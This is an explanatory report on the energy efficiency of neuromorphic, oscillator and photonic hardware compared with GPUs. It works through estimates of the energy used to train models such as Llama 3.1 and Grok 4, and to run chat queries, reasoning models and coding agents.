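# The energy efficiency of neuromorphic, resonant and photonic computing, and whether energy limits will stop AI scaling

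## What is being compared, and what would count as a plateau?

Neuromorphic, resonant and photonic computing use experimental hardware that calculates with nerve-like pulses, coupled oscillators and light, respectively. Some researchers and companies expect this hardware to run artificial intelligence (AI) on a small fraction of the electricity that today's digital chips use. Much of the interest comes from AI's demand for power. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) reports that the power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and that the power requirements of data centres have doubled along with it.

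That trend has led to two disputes. One is about how much energy the alternative hardware would save, and the other is about whether electricity supply will limit AI's growth without it. People on all sides use the same few units and terms, often loosely, and much of the disagreement disappears once these are clearly defined.

### Energy, power and operations

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which a machine uses it. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills state energy in watt-hours. A one-watt device that runs for an hour uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. A gigawatt is a billion watts, so a site that drew one gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 trillion watt-hours.

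Some of Ostrovsky's examples show how much energy AI uses. A free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. An average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day. AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

A grid connection limits power, while the electricity bill for one answer or one training run depends on energy. Power can stay the same even when each answer takes less energy. For example, a chip that uses half the energy per answer but gives twice as many answers per second draws as much power as the chip it replaces.

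An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers call it a FLOP when it uses floating-point numbers. Training, which sets a model's parameters from data, takes around 10²⁶ operations for a recent leading model, by Ostrovsky's figures. Inference, in which the finished model produces an answer, takes something like 10¹⁴ per response. Most of these operations come in pairs, because a neural network mainly computes weighted sums, which it does by multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call each pair a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and usually count it as two operations, as Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* does. Comparing one chip's energy per MAC directly with another's energy per operation therefore introduces a factor-of-two error.

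Chipmakers quote efficiency in TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel:

1 TOPS/W = 10¹² operations per joule = 1 picojoule per operation

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. TOPS/W and picojoules per operation are inverses, so 15 TOPS/W is 1/15, or about 0.067, picojoules per operation, and about 0.13 picojoules per MAC.

An ordinary chip's rated efficiency depends on the length of the numbers it processes. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists Nvidia's B200 at about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a power rating of 1,000 watts. That is 2.25 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), or 0.44 picojoules per operation. Google's Ironwood chip, at roughly 600 watts, performs 2,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and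 4,614 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives 3.8 and 7.7 TOPS/W. Sellers can double the figure again by assuming that half the parameters are zeros that the chip skips, which is called sparsity.

All of these are ratings, a top speed divided by a power limit, and chips in use seldom reach them. Patel and Singh explain that while a language model generates text, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. A rough calculation suggests how much this and other overheads can matter. At the B200's rating, the 10¹⁴ operations behind one chatbot response would take 44 joules, or 0.012 watt-hours. The estimate of 0.6 watt-hours is about fifty times that. Some of the gap arises because the larger number includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and both inputs are approximate. But much of the gap is probably real, and a better TOPS/W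 rating need not shrink it in proportion.

### The hardware

Conventional digital accelerators are the baseline for every claimed saving. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of multiplications in parallel and bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI chips, according to an estimate cited by Patel and Singh. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), such as Ironwood, are more specialised, with a fixed grid of multiply-accumulate circuits at their core. Both kinds keep most of a large model's parameters in separate memory chips and fetch them during the calculation.

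Neuromorphic chips are modeled on nerve cells. They keep memory beside the computing units, so data travels only a short distance, and they work mainly when a signal, or spike, arrives, so inactive parts of a network use little energy. The usual example is Intel's research chip Loihi 2. It has 120 small cores, each with its own memory, and the cores send only nonzero messages, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025).

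Coupled-oscillator hardware represents a value by an oscillator's frequency or its phase (its position in its cycle relative to the others). Connections between the oscillators pull their phases together or push them apart until the network settles into a pattern, which the machine reads out as the answer. In *Un-0*, an image generator from the American startup Unconventional AI, the oscillators start at random phases and end in an arrangement that a decoder turns into a picture, though so far the model has run on a software simulation of the oscillators. A survey, *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing* (2018), distinguishes this approach from neuromorphic chips by the physical interaction between oscillators. Spiking hardware may also use the timing of pulses, but it does not need oscillators that act on one another.

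Photonic processors do part of their arithmetic with light, usually the multiplication of a list of inputs by a grid of parameters. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) traces the path of a number through such a processor. A converter turns the digital value into a voltage, a modulator encodes the voltage in laser light, and the light passes through a circuit whose settings represent the parameters. A photodetector, an amplifier and a second converter then turn the result back into a digital value. Because no practical optical memory exists, the parameters of a large model must be stored in electronic memory, so a photonic processor for language models is a hybrid of optics and electronics.

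### The several meanings of "resonant"

In the sections below, "resonant" hardware means coupled oscillators. The word is also used in three neighbouring fields, and energy savings reported in one are not evidence of savings in another.

Some neuromorphic research uses resonate-and-fire neurons. The standard artificial spiking neuron adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away, and it fires when the total crosses a threshold. It therefore responds to the amount of input but is mostly insensitive to its rhythm. A resonate-and-fire neuron behaves more like a weight on a damped spring, with a natural frequency equal to the square root of the spring's stiffness. Inputs in time with that frequency build up its swing, and it fires when the swing is large enough. Micheli, Gallicchio and Tomen (2026), in *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics*, compare a mixed population of these neurons to a bank of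 tuning forks. Because the neurons still communicate by spikes, they belong with neuromorphic computing.

Reversible logic uses a different sort of resonator, which is part of the power supply, while the chip calculates with ordinary ones and zeros. A conventional chip turns the electrical energy of each calculation into heat. The London company Vaire Computing builds chips whose supply voltage rises and falls gradually, so that some of the energy flows back for the next operation.

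Photonic processors often contain microring resonators, tiny loops that respond to one wavelength of light. Tuning a ring changes how it splits that wavelength between a positive and a negative output, and the split represents one parameter of the model. The rings do not settle jointly into an answer.

### Measurements, projections and goals

Vaire also shows how far an efficiency target can be from a measured result. In August 2025, its test chip, Ice River, used around 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That makes it about 1.4 times as efficient. In an interview with eeNews Europe, the company said it aims to build an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the efficiency of a conventional one.

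Projections fall between measurements and goals. In a projection, researchers estimate a chip's energy use from a model of its circuit. The photonic projections by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues are more careful than most because they include the converters and amplifiers around the optical part, but they still assume ideal passive optics. Their microring design could reach 15 TOPS/W at best. To exceed 10 TOPS/W, it would need settings that hold without power and parameter grids larger than 100 by 100, which is about the size at which the researchers expect the available optical bandwidth to run out.

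Some projections are much simpler. Micheli and her co-authors report up to 19 times lower energy than a comparable network of non-spiking oscillators. They counted the additions and multiplications in each network and multiplied them by standard figures for the energy each operation uses. They did not run the test on a neuromorphic chip. A count like that can show that a method needs less arithmetic, but not how much electricity a whole machine would use.

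Announced goals are the claims least tied to an actual device. Unconventional AI aims for a 1,000-fold gain within five years, according to a slide in Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, but the company has yet to demonstrate the chips meant to achieve it.

Measured efficiency also depends on the test. Intel (2024) reported 15 TOPS/W in a hardware test of Hala Point, a machine of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The test network received random noise as input, kept about one in ten of its connections, and had only 10% of its neurons active. The same announcement lists 20,000 trillion operations per second, but a capacity of only 380 trillion connections processed per second. At two operations per connection, that capacity equals 760 trillion operations per second, less than a twentieth of the listed figure, so Intel presumably counted multiplications that the sparse network skipped.

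Efficiency figures also depend on which components the measurement includes. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) lists the photonic accelerator PACE at 4.21 TOPS/W without laser power and 2.38 TOPS/W with it. The 160 TOPS/W reported for Taichi, another photonic processor, covers only the chip.

| Hardware | TOPS/W | Picojoules per operation | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
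| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 2.25 | 0.44 | Rated speed over rated power | Patel and Singh |
| Google Ironwood, 8-bit | 7.7 | 0.13 | Rated speed over approximate power | Patel and Singh |
| Hala Point, 8-bit | 15 | 0.067 | Measured, on random noise | Intel |
| PACE, laser included | 2.38 | 0.42 | Reported for a packaged device | *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* |
| Photonic design with microrings | up to 15 | 0.067 or more | Simulated | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues |

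The table leaves out oscillators partly because there is no chip to list and partly because TOPS/W suits them badly. An oscillator network settles into an answer instead of carrying out a countable series of multiplications. The fair comparison is energy per finished result, such as one image of equal quality, including the readout and control circuits. That measure would also be better for the other kinds of hardware, but few developers publish it.

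### Three claims about a power limit

"Power will limit AI" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in what it would take to prove them.

In the mildest version, power shortages delay single projects. This already happens. Ostrovsky describes AI companies that could not get grid connections fast enough and turned to on-site generators, usually burning natural gas. A late data centre is expensive for its owner, but the industry's total computing can still grow on schedule because other sites open in the meantime.

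A stronger claim is that limits on power slow the growth of computing as a whole. If total computing had been doubling every year and began doubling only every two years, it would grow nearly sixfold over five years instead of 32-fold. Many business plans would fail as a result, but this would not be a plateau, because computing would still be growing.

A plateau means that total computing stops growing and stays flat for years. Power is the cause only if buyers have the money and the chips and lack only the electricity. Waiting lists for grid connections are good evidence of delays, but not of a plateau. Other shortages can also stop growth. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's expectation that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, will last at least until the end of 2027. In The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an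 oscillator architecture*, Naveen Rao, the founder of Unconventional AI, forecasts that power will be the fundamental limit within a few years, but it is unclear which of the three claims he would defend.

A plateau would require more than flat power. The rate at which the world's AI chips compute is their power multiplied by the operations they complete per joule. If power stayed level while the average chip in service became twice as efficient, computing would double. It stops growing only if efficiency stalls as well, or if power falls as fast as efficiency rises. The dispute over hardware therefore affects the dispute over limits, because a chip that used far less energy for the same work would let computing grow on a fixed supply of electricity.

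Model capability is another separate quantity. Better software and hardware keep lowering the cost of training and running a model at a given level of ability, as Ostrovsky notes, though developers have so far spent more than the savings on larger models. If the amount of computing stayed flat, those improvements could still make models more capable. It is harder to say how long the improvements would continue, because finding them also takes computing. AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

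## How much energy does it take to train a large model?

The largest training run with a public energy estimate is Grok 4's. Elon Musk's company xAI released this language model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. Like most published figures for training energy, this one was calculated rather than metered. The method is easiest to follow with an older model whose developer disclosed most of the inputs.

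### The calculation, worked for Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. An estimate of its training energy needs three quantities:

energy = total operations ÷ useful operations per second per chip × power per chip, including overhead

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the word fragments that text is split into. The network performs about one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how that parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a little over 15 trillion tokens, which gives at least 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

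Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at a time. Each completed 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. At 400 trillion operations per second, the run needed 28 million GPU-hours.

An H100 has a power rating of 700 watts, but it also needs processors, network switches, fans and cooling. For the whole facility, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the American electricity research institute wrote with Epoch AI, provides a useful reference point. xAI's Colossus data centre had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts for at least 100,000 H100s, so about 1,500 watts per chip. Then:

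1,500 watts ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 3.75 picojoules per operation

4 × 10²⁵ operations × 3.75 picojoules = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 42 GWh

At its rated speed and power, an H100 would use about 0.7 picojoules per operation. The actual training run used more than five times as much, partly because the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed and partly because the surrounding equipment doubled the power used per chip. Comparisons between GPUs and new hardware can therefore differ by a factor of five depending on which figure they use.

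Meta's model card, the data sheet published with the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11% more than the calculation gives. Lost time probably explains much of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, though the chips spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

At 1,500 watts per chip, Meta's chip-hours would use 46 GWh. But 1,500 watts is a peak, and chips in training usually draw less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data. Each server had eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but the most demanding training job averaged 7.8 kilowatts, or 76% of the rating. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37%, while a model calibrated to the measurements was off by about 11%.

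The highest measured average power works out to 974 watts per GPU. Multiplying that by Meta's GPU-hours gives 30 GWh, or 36 GWh after adding 20% for cooling and power conversion. A reasonable estimate of the energy used to train Llama 3.1 405B is therefore about 35 to 46 GWh.

Figures from Meta's model card give a much lower estimate of 22 GWh. The card reports carbon emissions but not total energy, so this estimate multiplies the card's power figure of 700 watts per GPU by the number of GPU hours. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) describes estimates from rated chip power as an upper bound, because chips typically draw 60 to 80% of their rating. That is true for the chips alone, but the estimate is too low for a whole data centre, because the energy it leaves out for other equipment is greater than the amount by which it overstates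 the chips' use.

### Grok 4 and later models

Epoch AI used the same method for Grok 4, starting from an estimate of 246 million H100-hours. It multiplied the H100's 700-watt rating by 2.03 for other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three-quarters of the result because average draw is below the peak. This gives about 1,280 watts per GPU and 310 GWh in total.

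The hours are the least certain input, because Epoch AI inferred them from what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant, but gives no error range for the energy.

The possible error can be gauged from Epoch AI's separate estimate that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To finish those in 246 million GPU-hours, each GPU would have needed to complete about 565 trillion useful operations per second, 40% more than in Meta's run. xAI may have managed this by using numbers with fewer bits for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. At Meta's speed, the run would have used about 440 GWh. The published energy figure is probably accurate to within a factor of two, but not to within 10%.

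The run's 310 GWh would supply electricity for about 29,000 American homes for a year. Ostrovsky compares the run to the yearly energy use of a town of 4,000 Americans, which makes it sound smaller than it was because Epoch AI's figure for energy use per American includes all energy, such as fuel for cars and factories.

Developers of open models disclose more. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training its 70-billion-parameter model, which took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, used 5 GWh. The estimate assumes that each chip draws 560 watts, and it matches 4,096 chips running for 90 days, the developers' estimate of a realistic schedule. At that wattage, the roughly 6 million GPU-hours recorded, which exclude failures and downtime, would give only 3.4 GWh.

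The same formula gives about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026. The Decoder reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. According to Nvidia, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the training chips drew as much power as Grok 4's and ran at 15 to 35% of an H100's rated speed, training took roughly 10 to 23 GWh. This estimate excludes any later training.

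Training energy is harder to estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a September survey, reports that developers have not disclosed the full training compute or energy for several recent models. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers the number of training operations from a model's benchmark scores. Grok 4's training run is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of, but there may have been larger ones.

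Newer models do not always need larger training runs. Epoch AI's database, as reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, lists about 4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 6 × 10²⁵ for its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5's run would have used roughly 40 to 65 GWh at the energy per operation implied by the Grok 4 and Llama estimates.

| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Energy | Basis of the energy figure |
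|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵, disclosed | 30.8 million, disclosed | 35–46 GWh | Calculated from Meta's hours |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7 × 10²⁴, disclosed | about 6 million, disclosed | 5 GWh, without cooling | Developer's estimate in *Apertus* |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶, inferred | 246 million, inferred | 310 GWh, perhaps off by a factor of two | Epoch AI's estimate |
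| GPT-5 (2025) | 6 × 10²⁵, inferred | unknown | 40–65 GWh | Rough calculation from operations |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 10²⁵, calculated | unknown | 10–23 GWh | Rough calculation from parameters and tokens |

### What the final run leaves out

All these figures cover only the run that produced the released model, and some cover only part of that run. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* that many developers publish estimates for final runs but say comparatively little about the work that led up to them.

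*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on the Swiss models' successors, is an exception. The logged training runs, which built on the earlier models, used about 1.1 GWh. The whole project received 9 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 5 GWh, so the logged runs account for a little over a fifth of the total. They exclude, among other things, evaluation, small comparison experiments and the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

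Three commercial developers also spent most of their research and development computing budgets on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, in periods that ended in 2025. The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models.

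The Chinese companies' total spending comes from their stock market filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from operation counts, chip utilisation and rental prices. The resulting shares are very uncertain. Excluding its video models, for instance, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6 to 24%.

These are also shares of spending, not energy, and the final run's share of energy is probably somewhat higher. Chips used for research spend more time idle between jobs or recovering from failed ones, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. In Newkirk and colleagues' data, the server drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle, less than a quarter of its draw in heavy training.

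Sources differ on whether the final run includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Denain and Wu include it, while the logged figure for Apertus 1.5 excludes all such later training. Reinforcement learning also uses hardware inefficiently, because the model has to generate its attempts piece by piece. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach at most 20% of their rated speed in this phase. An estimate that multiplies all operations by the energy per operation of ordinary training will therefore be too low for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

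Multiplying the energy of a final run by ten won't always give the energy of the research behind it. Applied to Grok 4, OpenAI's ratio would imply about 3.2 trillion watt-hours, more than Colossus could have supplied in a year even at 300 megawatts, the grid draw that EPRI expected after the site doubled in size. Smaller projects can also have much lower overheads. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* reports that, for an older family of Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters, early research took 10.7 megawatt-hours and the main training runs took 41.6.

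OpenAI's disclosed power capacity offers another way to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's computing fleet grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training. If the fleet had run at full power all year, research and training would have used about 5 trillion watt-hours, 16 times the estimate for Grok 4. Actual use was probably lower, but the final training run of any one model was still a small part of it.

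### Why power matters more than total energy

Existing power plants can readily supply the energy for a single training run. Grok 4's training used 310 GWh, which the largest American power plant, with a capacity of about 7 gigawatts by Ostrovsky's figures, would generate in under two days at full output. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, a small part of the run's $490 million total cost.

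The difficulty is supplying enough power to one site for months. A training run that uses 310 GWh over 100 days draws an average of 129 megawatts. EPRI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts each, up from 22 megawatts for the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. Colossus accounted for 5% of the peak demand on Memphis's utility. A region with plenty of electricity over a year can still lack a substation or power line that can carry this load to a single site.

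A developer could reduce the power by using fewer chips for longer. Spread over a full year, the same 310 GWh would need only 35 megawatts. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But many runs now last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow more slowly because AI changes too quickly for developers to wait much longer for a result. Further growth would then have to come from running more chips at once, at one site or across several.

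The load is also uneven. Thousands of GPUs work in step, and when they all pause to exchange results or save their progress, demand drops abruptly. While training Llama 3, Meta saw power demand swing instantly by tens of megawatts, which it described as stretching the limits of the grid. A site therefore needs a grid connection that can handle sudden changes as well as the peak load.

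## How much energy does it take to run a large model?

A large model uses energy once for training and again for every request it handles. A short chatbot answer takes roughly 0.2 to 0.6 watt-hours, and a long task for a coding agent can take several hundred. Most of this variation comes from the number of tokens and how many requests a server handles at once.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

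A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decoding need about the same arithmetic per token, but decoding moves far more data. In prefill, the chip fetches each parameter from memory once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens. In decoding, it fetches the parameters again for each new token, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

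The model also keeps intermediate results for every previous token in a store called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them. The chip reads the whole cache each time it generates a token, so a longer prompt increases the energy needed for every token of the answer.

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, turned this into a formula. They derived its form from the operations and memory accesses of each phase, then fitted it to measurements of 13 models on Nvidia's H100. Its average error is about 12%. In simplified notation:

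energy = A × input tokens + output tokens × (B × (input tokens + ½ × output tokens) + C)

A is the energy needed to process one prompt token, B is the energy needed to attend to one earlier token while generating a new one, and C is the energy needed for the rest of the work on each new token. The ½ appears because, on average, half the answer is already in the cache when the model generates a new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, A is about 0.018 joules, B is 0.000034 joules and C is 0.025 joules.

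Reading a 5,000-token prompt therefore takes 89 joules. At the end of a 247-token answer, generating one more token takes 0.20 joules, about 11 times as much as reading one token of the prompt. If the prompt is 68,000 tokens long, generating that token takes 2.35 joules.

### Batching and model size

Providers reduce the energy used per answer in decoding by batching, or generating many users' answers at once. The chip fetches each parameter once per step and uses it for every answer in the batch. But each conversation needs its own cache, and long conversations leave less memory for other users.

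In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used per token by a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. When the model solved maths problems one at a time, it generated 48 tokens per second at about 30 joules each. When chat requests arrived at 16 per second, it generated 1,494 tokens per second at 0.92 joules each. The server drew about 1,400 watts in both cases, so almost all of the 32-fold difference in energy per token came from generating more tokens per second.

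*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of 46 models, larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The delay between tokens also grew, so each user waits longer, which limits how large a provider can make its batches.

Model size affects energy use mainly through the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Chung and colleagues compared two models of about 30 billion parameters, and the one that activates only 3 billion at a time used 3.6 times less energy per token. Inactive parameters still add to energy use because they take up memory. A 235-billion-parameter model that activates 22 billion used more energy than a conventional model with 32 billion because it needed extra GPUs to hold its parameters.

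### What the estimates for a chat message include

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement from a large provider. Google recorded the power of the machines that serve its Gemini assistant and divided the energy they used by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours.

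The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours for the median Gemini prompt. Adding the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines brings the total to 0.20. Machines kept idle in case of a surge or a failure raise it to 0.22, and cooling and power conversion raise it to 0.24. Google also calculated a figure of 0.10 watt-hours in the style of a narrow benchmark, counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. Google's highest and lowest figures for the same prompt, both from the same month, therefore differ by a factor of 2.4.

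Other operators may need to multiply chip-only figures by more than Google's ratio of 1.7. GPU readings missed 41 to 45% of the energy that Luo and colleagues' server used, not counting building cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, which would mean multiplying a GPU reading by 2.5.

Google's 0.24 watt-hours excludes training, but Epoch AI's 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's answer includes a share of development energy. Ostrovsky does not break that figure down, but it can be roughly reconstructed. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt used 0.3 watt-hours, excluding development. About half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, so adding a proportional share would double the estimate to 0.6.

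Training's share of a model's lifetime energy use depends on how many answers the model gives before its developer retires it. In a worked example from the climate-software company Watershed, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), training makes up 32 to 56% of emissions, depending on the number of tokens assumed over the model's lifetime. No developer of a leading model discloses its model's lifetime token count.

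Microsoft researchers reached a result similar to Google's by simulation. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) combined the power draw of H100 servers with published speeds for open models of more than 200 billion parameters. It estimated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical 300-token answer, with half of all cases between 0.16 and 0.60. The estimate covers whole servers and cooling, but not idle machines.

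Independent benchmarks cover open models, but the two best known give very different results. Version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY benchmark, announced in February (*Release*, 2026), imitates a busy commercial service by running many requests in each batch. AI Energy Score, a project led by a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, runs one request at a time so that models are easy to compare. Both report only GPU energy. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16-bit precision, Oviedo and colleagues list 0.04 watt-hours per query from ML.ENERGY and 1.72 from AI Energy Score.

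Batching is probably the main cause of that 43-fold gap, given its 32-fold effect on Luo and colleagues' server. Different prompts and answer lengths may account for some of the gap, but scope cannot explain it. The ML.ENERGY figure is the better estimate of a popular chatbot's energy use. AI Energy Score is useful for ranking models, and its conditions are closer to those of someone running a model alone on a private server.

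| Query | Watt-hours | What the figure counts | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, batched | 0.04 | GPUs | Measured | ML.ENERGY, listed by Oviedo and colleagues |
| Median Gemini prompt, narrow scope | 0.10 | AI chips, best data centres | Measured | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Median Gemini prompt, full scope | 0.24 | Servers, idle machines, cooling | Measured | Elsworth and colleagues |
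| 300-token answer, large open models | 0.31 | Servers, cooling | Simulated | Oviedo and colleagues |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 | Answer plus a share of development | Estimated | Ostrovsky |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one request at a time | 1.72 | GPUs | Measured | AI Energy Score, listed by Oviedo and colleagues |

These figures also go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through changes to the models. That measurement is now a year and a half old. Gemini may use much less energy today for the same kind of answer, or more if its answers have become longer.

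### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users often see little or none of this text, but the server still generates it token by token, like any other output.

Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 GPU with and without reasoning. In ordinary conversation without reasoning, it generated 627 tokens per answer at 0.151 joules each, for a total of 95 joules, or 0.026 watt-hours. With reasoning, on graduate-level science questions, it generated 7,035 tokens per answer at 0.312 joules each, or 0.61 watt-hours in total.

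The long answers took 23 times as much energy as the short ones. They had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took twice as much energy, partly because the GPU had to read longer caches and partly because it processed smaller batches. Its memory had room for only 128 long answers at a time, compared with 512 short ones.

AI Energy Score found a similar ratio. According to Fortune (2025), reasoning models used 30 times as much energy on average to answer 1,000 prompts as models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off.

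But the ratio was much smaller when Luo and colleagues gave their model the same maths problems with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it wrote 75% more tokens on problems from a hard competition and 21% more on an easier set, and energy rose in proportion. Even without reasoning, the model wrote about 6,000 tokens of working for each competition problem. Reasoning therefore seems to increase energy use most when a direct answer would have been short. Chung and colleagues' ratio also reflects a change of task, from conversation to science problems.

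In Luo and colleagues' test, energy per token hardly changed as the answers got longer, probably because the server handled one problem at a time. Fetching the parameters for a single user takes so much energy that a longer cache makes little difference.

### Coding agents

A coding agent works in a loop. It calls a model, reads a file or runs a command based on the model's output, and then calls the model again with the result. Each call includes everything that has happened so far, so the input grows with every step. Providers keep the KV cache between calls, so the model only processes what is new.

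Production data from GitHub's Copilot agent, cited by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, shows how lopsided the calls are. The median call has 68,000 input tokens, of which about 63,000 are already in the cache, and the model writes 247. For Llama 3.1 8B, their formula gives:

5,000 new input tokens × 0.018 joules ≈ 89 joules

247 output tokens × 2.35 joules ≈ 580 joules

669 joules ÷ 3,600 = 0.19 watt-hours

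Without the saved cache, the call would take 1,788 joules. The cache saves most of the energy needed for reading, but the GPU must still access all 68,000 tokens each time it generates a new one.

A session of 24 such calls would use about 4.5 watt-hours in the GPU. If GPUs account for 40% of the data centre's power, the session would use about 11 watt-hours in total. These figures are for a much smaller model than programmers usually choose for such work.

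For those models, outsiders have to estimate the energy per token. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) derived an estimate from a published figure for a chatbot query, then multiplied it by the token counts in his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens, and used an estimated 41 watt-hours. Hunner (2026) reports that a day's work came to about 1,300 watt-hours.

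The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used Claude Code more heavily, typing 1,138 prompts over eight weeks, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. These led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt. His median session used about 600 watt-hours.

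The token counts are exact, but the energy could be anywhere from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, so the result depends heavily on how much energy a cache read uses. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of a new token because AI companies charge about 10% of the price, though price is weak evidence about energy. In the Copilot example above, a cached token uses about a third as much energy as a new one. The fraction should be lower for large models, since the energy needed to read new tokens grows with the square of a model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), while the energy needed to consult old ones grows only in proportion to it, so his 10% is plausible.

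Luo and colleagues directly measured the electricity a server used while their agent attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The server used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours, per task. Its average draw was 1,406 watts, so each task took about 35 minutes on average. The GPUs were nearly idle while the agent ran commands and tests, but the rest of the server kept drawing power.

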